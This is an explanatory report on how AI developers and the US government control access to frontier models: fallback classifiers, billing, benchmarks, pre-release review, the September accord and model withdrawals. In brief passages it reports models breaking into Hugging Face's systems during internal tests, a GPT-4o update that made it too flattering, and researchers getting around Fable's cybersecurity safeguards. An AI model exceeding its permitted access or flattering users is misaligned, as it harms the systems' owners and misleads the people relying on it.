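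Vaughan collected similar reports from Codex users. OpenAI's system flagged one user in April while they were tidying the interface of their own program, with no security work involved. Another lost time in a machine-learning competition. The reports show that the errors reached well beyond cybersecurity, but they can't establish an error rate because people who have no trouble rarely file a report.

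### Notice

Users can tell when a request has been refused, but an answer from a fallback model may look complete, so they need a notice even more after a fallback. Without one, a programmer who asked for a security review might release code believing that the stronger model had checked it.

Claude's apps show a notice explaining the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit it or send it to a weaker model themselves. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI recorded the answering model in its API logs but initially showed notices only in a test version of its command-line tool. It promised to add them to its other products within days.

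When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed in the system card that the model would give users less effective help with some work on building frontier AI models and would not tell them when it did so. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this restriction to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. After an outcry, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restriction entirely.

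Hiding a restriction makes it harder for attackers to test, but it can also mislead researchers. Even if the restriction affects only 0.03% of requests, that is 3,000 in every 10 million. Some of those could come from researchers comparing models, who would record the weakened answers as evidence of what Fable can do. A visible fallback withholds Fable's abilities just as well without distorting their results.

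Businesses that build on Claude through its API must configure fallback for each request, or a flagged request returns a refusal. The API response identifies the model that answered, but Bricken and colleagues warn that some switches leave no marker in the text stream and that only the usage record is reliable. If a business uses several agents on one task, one may move to Opus while the others stay on Fable. The business's customers will learn about any of this only if the business tells them.

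### Appeal

A user who thinks a classifier has made a mistake can complain, but this may not get the request answered. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic told customers to use a feedback command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps, and to submit an appeal form for API requests. It said these reports help tune the classifiers. OpenAI also asked Codex users to send feedback, and Vaughan quotes its staff giving one user a similar explanation.

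Feedback is probably enough when one harmless question gets a slightly worse answer, but it is a poor remedy when OpenAI has rerouted someone's whole account. That person could regain access through an identity check, but would have to hand over personal information to fix the company's mistake.

Reviewing every flagged request by hand would be impractical. At five minutes each, the 49,995 false alarms in the example would take more than 4,000 hours. If reviewers checked only contested requests, and users appealed 1% of the false alarms, the work would take about 42 hours. Reviewers might have to withhold some of their reasons, since a detailed explanation could help an attacker find the limits, but they could still correct the mistake and restore the account.

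### Who pays for a blocked request

In June, Anthropic didn't charge for input when a classifier blocked a request before Fable had produced any output. By September it had started charging for these requests if they set off the classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier AI development, even if they fall back to Opus. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. Requests blocked for cybersecurity reasons at the same stage remain free. If a classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and for the text already produced.

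Anthropic charges for the Opus answer at Opus rates, although it gives a credit for part of the cost of moving a long conversation to another model. A scientist who pays by use can therefore pay for both the request that Fable wouldn't answer and the answer from Opus. If Anthropic billed a blocked request at the normal rate, one containing 100,000 tokens of research papers would cost about $1 at Fable 5.1's input price of $10 per million tokens, not including the charge for Opus.

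Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. In biology, that does little to help legitimate virologists, because the classifier covers their requests by design. Refunding the charge after a successful appeal would remove much of the unfairness while still costing attackers money.

### Which model a benchmark score describes

Early testers of Fable 5 could not always tell which model they were scoring, and soon customers could not always tell which model they were using. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. By then Anthropic had added a stricter classifier that flagged ordinary coding more often. According to paddo, an outside benchmark company found that Fable 5's weights hadn't changed and that the hardest tasks were going to Opus 4.8.

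Anthropic now reports most Fable scores with the safeguards on, so fallbacks count towards the result. It reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervene. The previous Fable and Mythos models differed by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. paddo notes that the tasks responsible were unrelated to cybersecurity, so the gap partly reflects false alarms.

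The cybersecurity rows of Anthropic's table are easier to misread. The column headed Fable 5.2 contains scores of 76.3% and 89.6%, each labeled as a Mythos 5.2 score. The Opus 5.5 scores in those rows come from tests without safeguards. These scores are useful for judging what an attacker could do with the models, but an ordinary customer can't get that performance.

Even a score measured with the safeguards on applies only to the mixture of tasks tested. Suppose Fable solves 80% of a customer's tasks and its substitute solves 60%. If 10% of the tasks fall back, the customer's overall success rate is 78% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60%). For a security engineer whose tasks fall back 70% of the time, the rate is 66%. Customers would need separate scores for the two models and the fallback rate for their kind of work to estimate their own results.

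## Government review before release

Developers mostly choose their own access tiers, filters and fallbacks. Since June 2026, the US government has also asked to examine the most capable models before a developer's first outside partners get them. President Donald Trump set up this review by executive order, which does not need a vote in Congress. Developers take part voluntarily, but critics from several political camps doubt that a leading company could safely refuse.

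### What the order provides

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, determines when those abilities make a model a "covered frontier model". The order mentions no other danger. As worded, it would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological weapon unless the model was also good at hacking.

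The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, in three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30-day government preview ends when the first partners get the model, which may be months before the public does. It can also begin well after the company's own staff start using the model. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement, so a 30-day preview could have begun at least 12 days after they got it. Officials might have heard about the model sooner if Anthropic had asked for a designation during development.

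The order does not include a government approval step before release. It expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company could not rely on the order to challenge the NSA director's designation.

Joint selection gives officials a say in choosing trusted partners, which developers previously did alone. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order has no criteria for this choice, only the general aims of secure innovation and stronger critical infrastructure. A separate clause directs the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order doesn't require officials to follow that clause when choosing partners,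 but if they did, early access might reach organisations too small to interest a developer.

### What the wait costs defenders

A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The difference matters because partners can't use the model for repairs while only the government has access to it.

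The earlier example of 1,000 flaws, repaired at 60 a week, shows roughly how much is lost. Suppose attackers will have an equally capable model 13 weeks after the developer is ready to share its own.

| Government access before partners | Partners' head start | Flaws left when attackers catch up | Later exposure, in flaw-weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 13 weeks | 220 | 400 |
| 14 days | 11 weeks | 340 | 960 |
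| 30 days | 8.7 weeks | 480 | 1,900 |
| 90 days | 1 day | 990 | 8,190 |

The full 30 days would more than quadruple the later exposure, and the 90 days in the draft would have used up almost the entire head start. These figures assume no repairs during the government's review. If repairs continued at 60 a week, defenders would lose nothing by waiting.

The order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches should come first. This coordination is badly needed, because Project Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than maintainers could deal with them. But the order does not require the NSA to send the clearinghouse any flaws it finds while testing a model, and an intelligence agency may prefer to keep some of them for its own use.

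### Earlier voluntary testing, and Britain's institute

The government was already testing models before the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which examined models including OpenAI's o1 before release. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. On May 5, 2026, the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported. At the time, some officials favoured giving the government first access to new models but no power to block them, and the order Trump signed four weeks later is close to that.

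The order moved the most important judgement away from the Commerce Department, which had run this testing. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the new process, and Commerce is one of several departments and officials they must consult. BGR Group found that the May draft had not given the commerce secretary even a consulting role.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release. Unlike the NSA, it has let outsiders see some of its findings, including GPT-6.2 Astra's success against its simulated company network. Companies that defend real networks can learn from such a result, but not from a classified score. The American process might affect the British one. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the US national security law publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with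 foreign governments. If it does, developers could lose early testing by the Institute, which found weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The best-documented government intervention in an OpenAI release predates the framework. OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department's export-control directive had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers.

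Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities. The officials asked it to begin with a small group, so it released the model to about 20 partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a public post and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. The company objected more formally in its announcement. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI did not want this way of deciding access to become the "long-term default", but thought cooperation was the best way to widen access.

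Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. RANE describes the partners as entities vetted by the federal government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as writing only that it had shared their participation with the government. Officials who are told who the partners are can object, but officials who vet them must decide on each one. A company that failed vetting would have had no published criteria to cite in its defense.

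On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 went on general sale the next day, after a 13-day preview.

The 13-day delay was modest, but it came between partner access and public release, a period the order does not cover. The order provides for government access before the first partners get access. Yet the government's request determined when the public could use GPT-5.6. Officials published no finding about what worried them in June or what had changed by July, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay made anyone safer.

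The preview also did not affect OpenAI's own use of the model. Two days after general release, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model began breaking into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal tests.

### A framework that few people have read

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), although a White House official claimed to be working with "many more" companies. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework.

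Officials described the framework to invited companies the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that officials had no plans to publish it and would give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The public therefore knows about the framework mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. This definition is narrower than the order's in one respect, because the order makes no exception for open models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal, adds that officials were considering whether to include open models.

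Exempting open models means that the government doesn't review the releases a developer can never reverse. The practical case for the exemption is that foreign developers could still publish open models without American review, and people could still download them. But if the NSA found a flaw in an American open model before publication, it would still be worth knowing about.

"State-of-the-art" had no clear definition in August. In September, a person quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the definition amounted to the government telling developers that they would know a new frontier model when they made one. *Scoop* also listed other open questions, including how a developer should approach the government and who would have access to the model. The framework also lacked a standard for reporting incidents publicly, an obvious gap so soon after the attack on Hugging Face.

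Which models need review could change over time, depending on how a covered model is defined. If a covered model must match the best models of the day, one that qualifies in August could drop out by December because rivals have overtaken it, even though it can still break into the same systems. If the NSA instead sets a fixed level of cyber ability, more models will reach it each year, and some companies will have to deal with the agency for the first time.

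Companies left out of the briefing may not know enough to take part in the review, and Semafor reported concerns in the industry that they might not volunteer. In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. A small developer can't design its tests or plan a launch date around rules that its larger competitors have read and helped to edit.

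It is sensible to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the exact cyber tasks could train its model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn what the NSA looks for. But the government could publish its procedure without revealing the tests, including how long it keeps a model, which officials can use it, how it protects a company's secrets and how a developer can dispute a designation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling", according to Fortune (2026).

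The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner wrote in Lawfare. It still appears to be unpublished.

### Voluntary review or licensing

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the title of his Lawfare article. He argues that the administration now influences what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Together, he says, these powers work like a licence, although no single step amounts to licensing.

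Conner attributes companies' compliance to the export-control directive of June 12. After the government had forced one leading developer to withdraw its models, OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request two weeks later, whether or not officials threatened it. He adds that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic over a contract since February, and that the administration was defending in court its designation of the company as a "supply chain risk". Other developers could see the possible consequences of a dispute with the government.

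Conner also worries about favouritism. He argues that because the choice of trusted partners is secret, an administration could give its own party's national committee a new model before an election and refuse the other party. It could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He doesn't claim that either has happened, but nothing in the order's published text would reveal such a choice.

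Others whose politics mostly differ from Conner's reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says its author predicted involuntary licensing when Trump signed the order, before either the Anthropic directive or the GPT-5.6 preview. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the system was a "de facto licensing regime" and that he expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach, which Trump had campaigned against.

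The administration responds that the framework is voluntary. The order disclaims licensing, and officials consistently describe the process as cooperation with industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. Three developers edited the draft, which fits the description of the process as cooperative, and OpenAI's own account refers to a request.

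The law partly supports the administration. Just Security, another publication on national security law, points out that the order cites no statute that would let the government require licences, and predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to do so. But a court needs a decision to review, and a company that agrees to a request has none to challenge. When officials penalise a company under export law, they are using a different power.

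The administration has also weakened its case. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The libertarian think tank sees this as possible jawboning, in which officials use informal threats to get what they cannot legally demand. It worries that a future administration could use the same latitude against a model it considered biased or "too woke".

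Michael's remark makes it hard to believe that refusal carries no penalty, at least for the few companies that build the most capable closed models. The administration would have clearer evidence for its position if a developer declined a request, released its model on schedule and suffered no consequences.

The term "licensing" may make the process sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for a licence can usually read the criteria, learn why an official refused and appeal. OpenAI completed the review in 13 days, but the next developer cannot learn from that case or from the order what it would need to show.

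### The September accord and its deadlines

The administration reached a second agreement with developers on September 29, this one on how they control models internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the agreement as a sign that the US will stay with self-regulation.

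Members of the task force met the companies again on December 3 and agreed on some dates. The White House's statement, quoted in the Reuters report *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026), lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
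| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls on models |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord's technical controls are to monitor models' alignment around "critical areas". *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, has a longer quotation that names cybersecurity and biosecurity among these areas. The controls should ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The accord therefore covers more of what happens inside the laboratory than the June order, which concerns only what happens before partners get a model.

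But the companies have promised less than the dates might suggest. By the end of December, they only have to announce when the technical controls will be in place. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that "critical areas" had not been fully defined, so a company could set its timetable before knowing everything the controls must cover. The site also describes the board committees as a firm commitment for January, but the White House's wording allows a company to miss that date.

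The auditor's job is equally open to interpretation. OpenAI might argue that Apollo Research or another of its outside assessors already fills the role. The White House's summary doesn't mention the competence and independence that Illinois will require of its auditors. Each company had four weeks after the meeting to hire an auditor, which favours firms it already works with.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The Cato Institute finds it unclear which agency would judge whether a company had kept its commitments, or what would count as breaking them. This vagueness can help a company that does the minimum, but it can also hurt one that has fallen out with the administration, because officials could accuse it of breaking commitments that were never clearly defined.

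### Who should be able to stop a model

Most of these critics want the government to have some power to act. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These limits would apply whichever law the president used and would cover both open and closed models.

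He names two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Fortune (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Her objection applies to the June order, under which an intelligence chief makes the designation.

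The NSA knows things about foreign hacking that a civilian agency may not. A law could have the NSA run the classified tests and report its findings to a civilian official, who would decide on any restriction and defend it publicly as far as secrecy allowed.

Congress would also have to decide how much evidence the government needs, a point Conner leaves open. If officials had to prove that a model would cause serious harm, they might rarely be able to act in time, because tests before release miss so much. Hardly any frontier model would pass if the developer had to prove it safe, because no test can show that nobody will ever get around a model's safeguards.

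The government might be allowed to hold a release on reasonable suspicion for two weeks, about as long as GPT-5.6 waited, but need much stronger evidence to extend the hold. A mistaken initial hold would do the developer little harm, and officials would have a reason to finish their tests quickly.

The longer hold would need a court that can examine classified evidence and rule within days. When Congress passed its 2024 law on TikTok, also a national security dispute, it sent challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. A similar rule for AI would avoid months of argument over which court should hear a case. The company might still have to answer evidence it is not allowed to see, so the judges would probably need technical advisers independent of both sides.

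A power over releases would not stop a developer from using the same model internally. The export-control directive did restrict use inside Anthropic, but only because it covered the company's foreign employees. Congress would have to grant officials a separate power to halt internal use, and would probably have to require more evidence for it, since a halt could also stop researchers from fixing the fault that prompted it. A narrower order could disconnect a model from the internet, or bar it from work on its successor, while allowing safety tests to continue.

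Several senators have pressed the administration for information. In an August letter, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats complained about the administration's "unpredictable approach" to frontier AI. Conner called for hearings after the summer recess and said the next Congress should make them a priority if the current one did not hold them. The Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January, and any bill not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

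## What customers come to expect, and what happens when access ends

Stopping a model before its release mainly hurts the developer. After release, it also hurts customers, usually more the longer they have used the model. In June 2026 a US government order took Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. OpenAI and the Pentagon have ended access in other ways, or tried to, with mixed results.

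### How customers come to depend on a model

Customers often start to depend on a model through their software. Programmers adjust an application's instructions until one model answers reliably. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so switching means testing everything again. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists other things to check before a switch, including promises to customers, limits on data handling and industry-specific rules.

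Some businesses don't know which model they depend on. Their software may use a general name that always points to the newest model. A firm with that setting could have started using Fable 5 on June 9 without anyone deciding to.

Customers also come to expect certain data terms. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* reports that programmers liked Cursor partly for its zero-data-retention arrangements. A firm that has promised its own clients zero retention can't simply move to Fable, because Anthropic keeps that traffic for 30 days. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this rule "carries real costs for us with customers". A firm that stays on an older model to avoid the rule will face the same problem when Anthropic retires that model.

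Dependence on an AI model is harder to see in staff habits than in software. According to Anthropic, the Indian technology company Tata Consultancy Services plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and governments. The banks' customers and the hospitals' patients will then depend on Claude too, with two organizations between them and Anthropic, which can switch it off.

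People who use a chatbot for company or advice can also become attached to one model's manner. A business can test whether a replacement does the same job, but these users have no similar way to test whether a new model will suit them, and their only contract is usually a monthly subscription.

### What the terms promise

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. This covers planned retirements, but it did not help Fable's customers in June. It also doesn't guarantee that a model's filters will stay the same until the model is retired, or that the next model will behave like the old one.

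OpenAI has promised in its consumer terms to give notice and refund unused prepayments if it discontinues its services. Removing one model from ChatGPT leaves the service running, so a subscriber who paid mainly for that model gets little from this promise.

Large customers can negotiate better terms, though their own users may not benefit. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* describes part of Cursor's custom contract with OpenAI. If Cursor changed owners, OpenAI had a limited time to cancel. OpenAI chose to cancel and gave the maximum notice the contract provided, 76 days. The programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor had no say in the cancellation clause.

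### Fable 5's eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

Amazon resells Claude and has a large financial stake in Anthropic. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), from the trade site The State of AI, attributes the government's action partly to a call from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury secretary. Amazon said publicly that governments often seek its counsel on security risks, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Politico, as cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the administration also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

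At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

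Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It wrote that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the weakness was narrow and exposed only capabilities that other public models had. After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If those tests were sound, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in restoring access.

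The government's side is harder to judge because the government published no comparable evidence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible concern that a group linked to China might use the weakness to gain access to Mythos' abilities, but its sources for this are anonymous. Such intelligence could have justified acting before anyone knew how serious the weakness was, but it would not explain why the suspension lasted as long as it did.

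Anthropic also objected to the standard for the recall. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases if the same rule applied to every developer. That conclusion follows if any narrow bypass is enough for a recall, but the government never stated its standard. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set out in statute.

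The legal basis was also uncertain. Officials used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a specific company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A Harvard Law Review essay raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot use at all. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and faced a threat of prosecution, so it could hardly wait for a court ruling. It negotiated instead, and the legal question was still open when the controls ended.

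Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, when the government approved it for a set of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable, although it had far stronger safeguards. This sequence makes sense only if officials cared more about who was using a model than about what it would refuse, since they could check a list of 100 organisations but not Fable's customers. The approval left out Project Glasswing's foreign members, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to the programme's other partners at home and abroad.

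The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models that day, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set three conditions in a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these conditions or if circumstances changed.

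Anthropic has its own, more detailed list of commitments, in which it promises government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also assign technical staff to work with the testers, set aside computing power for them, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and show them its threat reports before publication.

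Customers got a product to which Anthropic had added a stricter classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. If Anthropic was right that the weakness was minor, programmers were putting up with those false alarms for very little added security.

### What businesses and resellers lost

The State of AI reports that Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and the coding tool GitHub Copilot all lost access to Fable at once. Sessions already running failed, while new requests went to another model without notice. That would have kept many applications working, but their owners may not have known which model they were using. These customers had contracts with Amazon or Microsoft, and neither company could restore Fable.

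These customers also waited longer to regain access. On July 1 Anthropic restored Fable on its own products, and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that access through the three companies returned soon afterwards. The article discloses that the publisher's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

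A business could still face legal risk after switching models. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might itself break export law if its foreign employees or contractors could still reach Fable through an internal tool. It advised clients to trace every connection to the model, check whether a supplier might keep sending requests to it, and record when access stopped and what replaced it. An American firm with no foreign staff did not face this risk, but it also lost access to the model.

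Subscribers lost most of a promotional period. After Fable returned, Anthropic let them use it for up to half their weekly allowance until July 7, a deadline it later extended to July 12, before charging for it separately.

The accounts describe interruptions more than lasting damage, probably because few businesses had rebuilt anything around the model in three days. The lasting effect may be on trust. In *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Willing (2026) called the suspension a warning for companies that use AI to serve customers. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

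### GPT-4o, the Pentagon and Cursor

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which many people had used for over a year. Some of the strongest complaints came from users who missed GPT-4o's warmth and described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before removing it again.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice in January. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be 100,000 people on a service with 100 million daily users.

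GPT-4o also shows why users' attachment is an awkward reason to keep a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. A model with that tendency could be worst for the people who rely on it most, who would also be the most upset to lose it. A month after GPT-4o's return, OpenAI was testing another way to deal with this, a router that sends emotional messages to a different model. With a router, users can still select a model but may not get its answers to every message.

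In the Pentagon's case, the customer ended access. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, neither the department nor its partners could then use Anthropic's products, so contractors lost access over a dispute they had no part in.

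The court case over the label was still unresolved in October. A ruling could settle whether the government may treat a supplier this way, but not necessarily which uses a developer must allow in its next contract.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor was about whether it could trust the coding tool's new owner. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models on November 12, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI said that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that it had to ensure the proper use of its forthcoming model, Astra.

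Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said OpenAI models made up about 5% of Cursor's traffic and complained that he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* explained that programmers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts and pay separately, although this would not work with autocomplete or background agents.

The cutoff never happened. On November 12 OpenAI extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

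OpenAI cites technical progress and stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their answers, but gives no details. Clubic relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new protections addressed OpenAI's original concern or whether other interests outweighed it.

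| Access at stake | Who acted | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | Restored to paying users within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | About two weeks | Retired |
| Claude at the Pentagon, February 2026 | Defense Department | A contract dispute came first | Still in court in October |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government | About 90 minutes | Restored July 1 |
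| OpenAI models in Cursor, November 2026 | OpenAI | 76 days | Cancelled before access ended |

### Why withdrawal becomes harder

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers is technically able to switch it off at any time, however many customers the model has. But each business that builds on the model makes a shutdown more disruptive, and the disruption grows as the business gives up its alternatives.

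A simple comparison shows the effect. Let *C* be the total cost to customers of withdrawing a model, *H* the harm that a newly discovered fault might cause, and *p* the chance that it causes that harm if the model stays available. Withdrawal is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*, or:

*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose 10,000 businesses use the model and the fault could cause $1 billion of harm. All the figures here are invented.

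| When the developer withdraws the model | Cost per business | Total cost | Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In the first week | $2,000 | $20 million | 2% |
| After a year, with no substitute ready | $50,000 | $500 million | 50% |
| After a year, with a tested substitute | $5,000 | $50 million | 5% |

The fault is equally dangerous in all three rows, but after a year without preparation, the chance of harm must be 25 times as high to justify the same decision by the developer. Evidence that strong may not exist until someone has exploited the fault.

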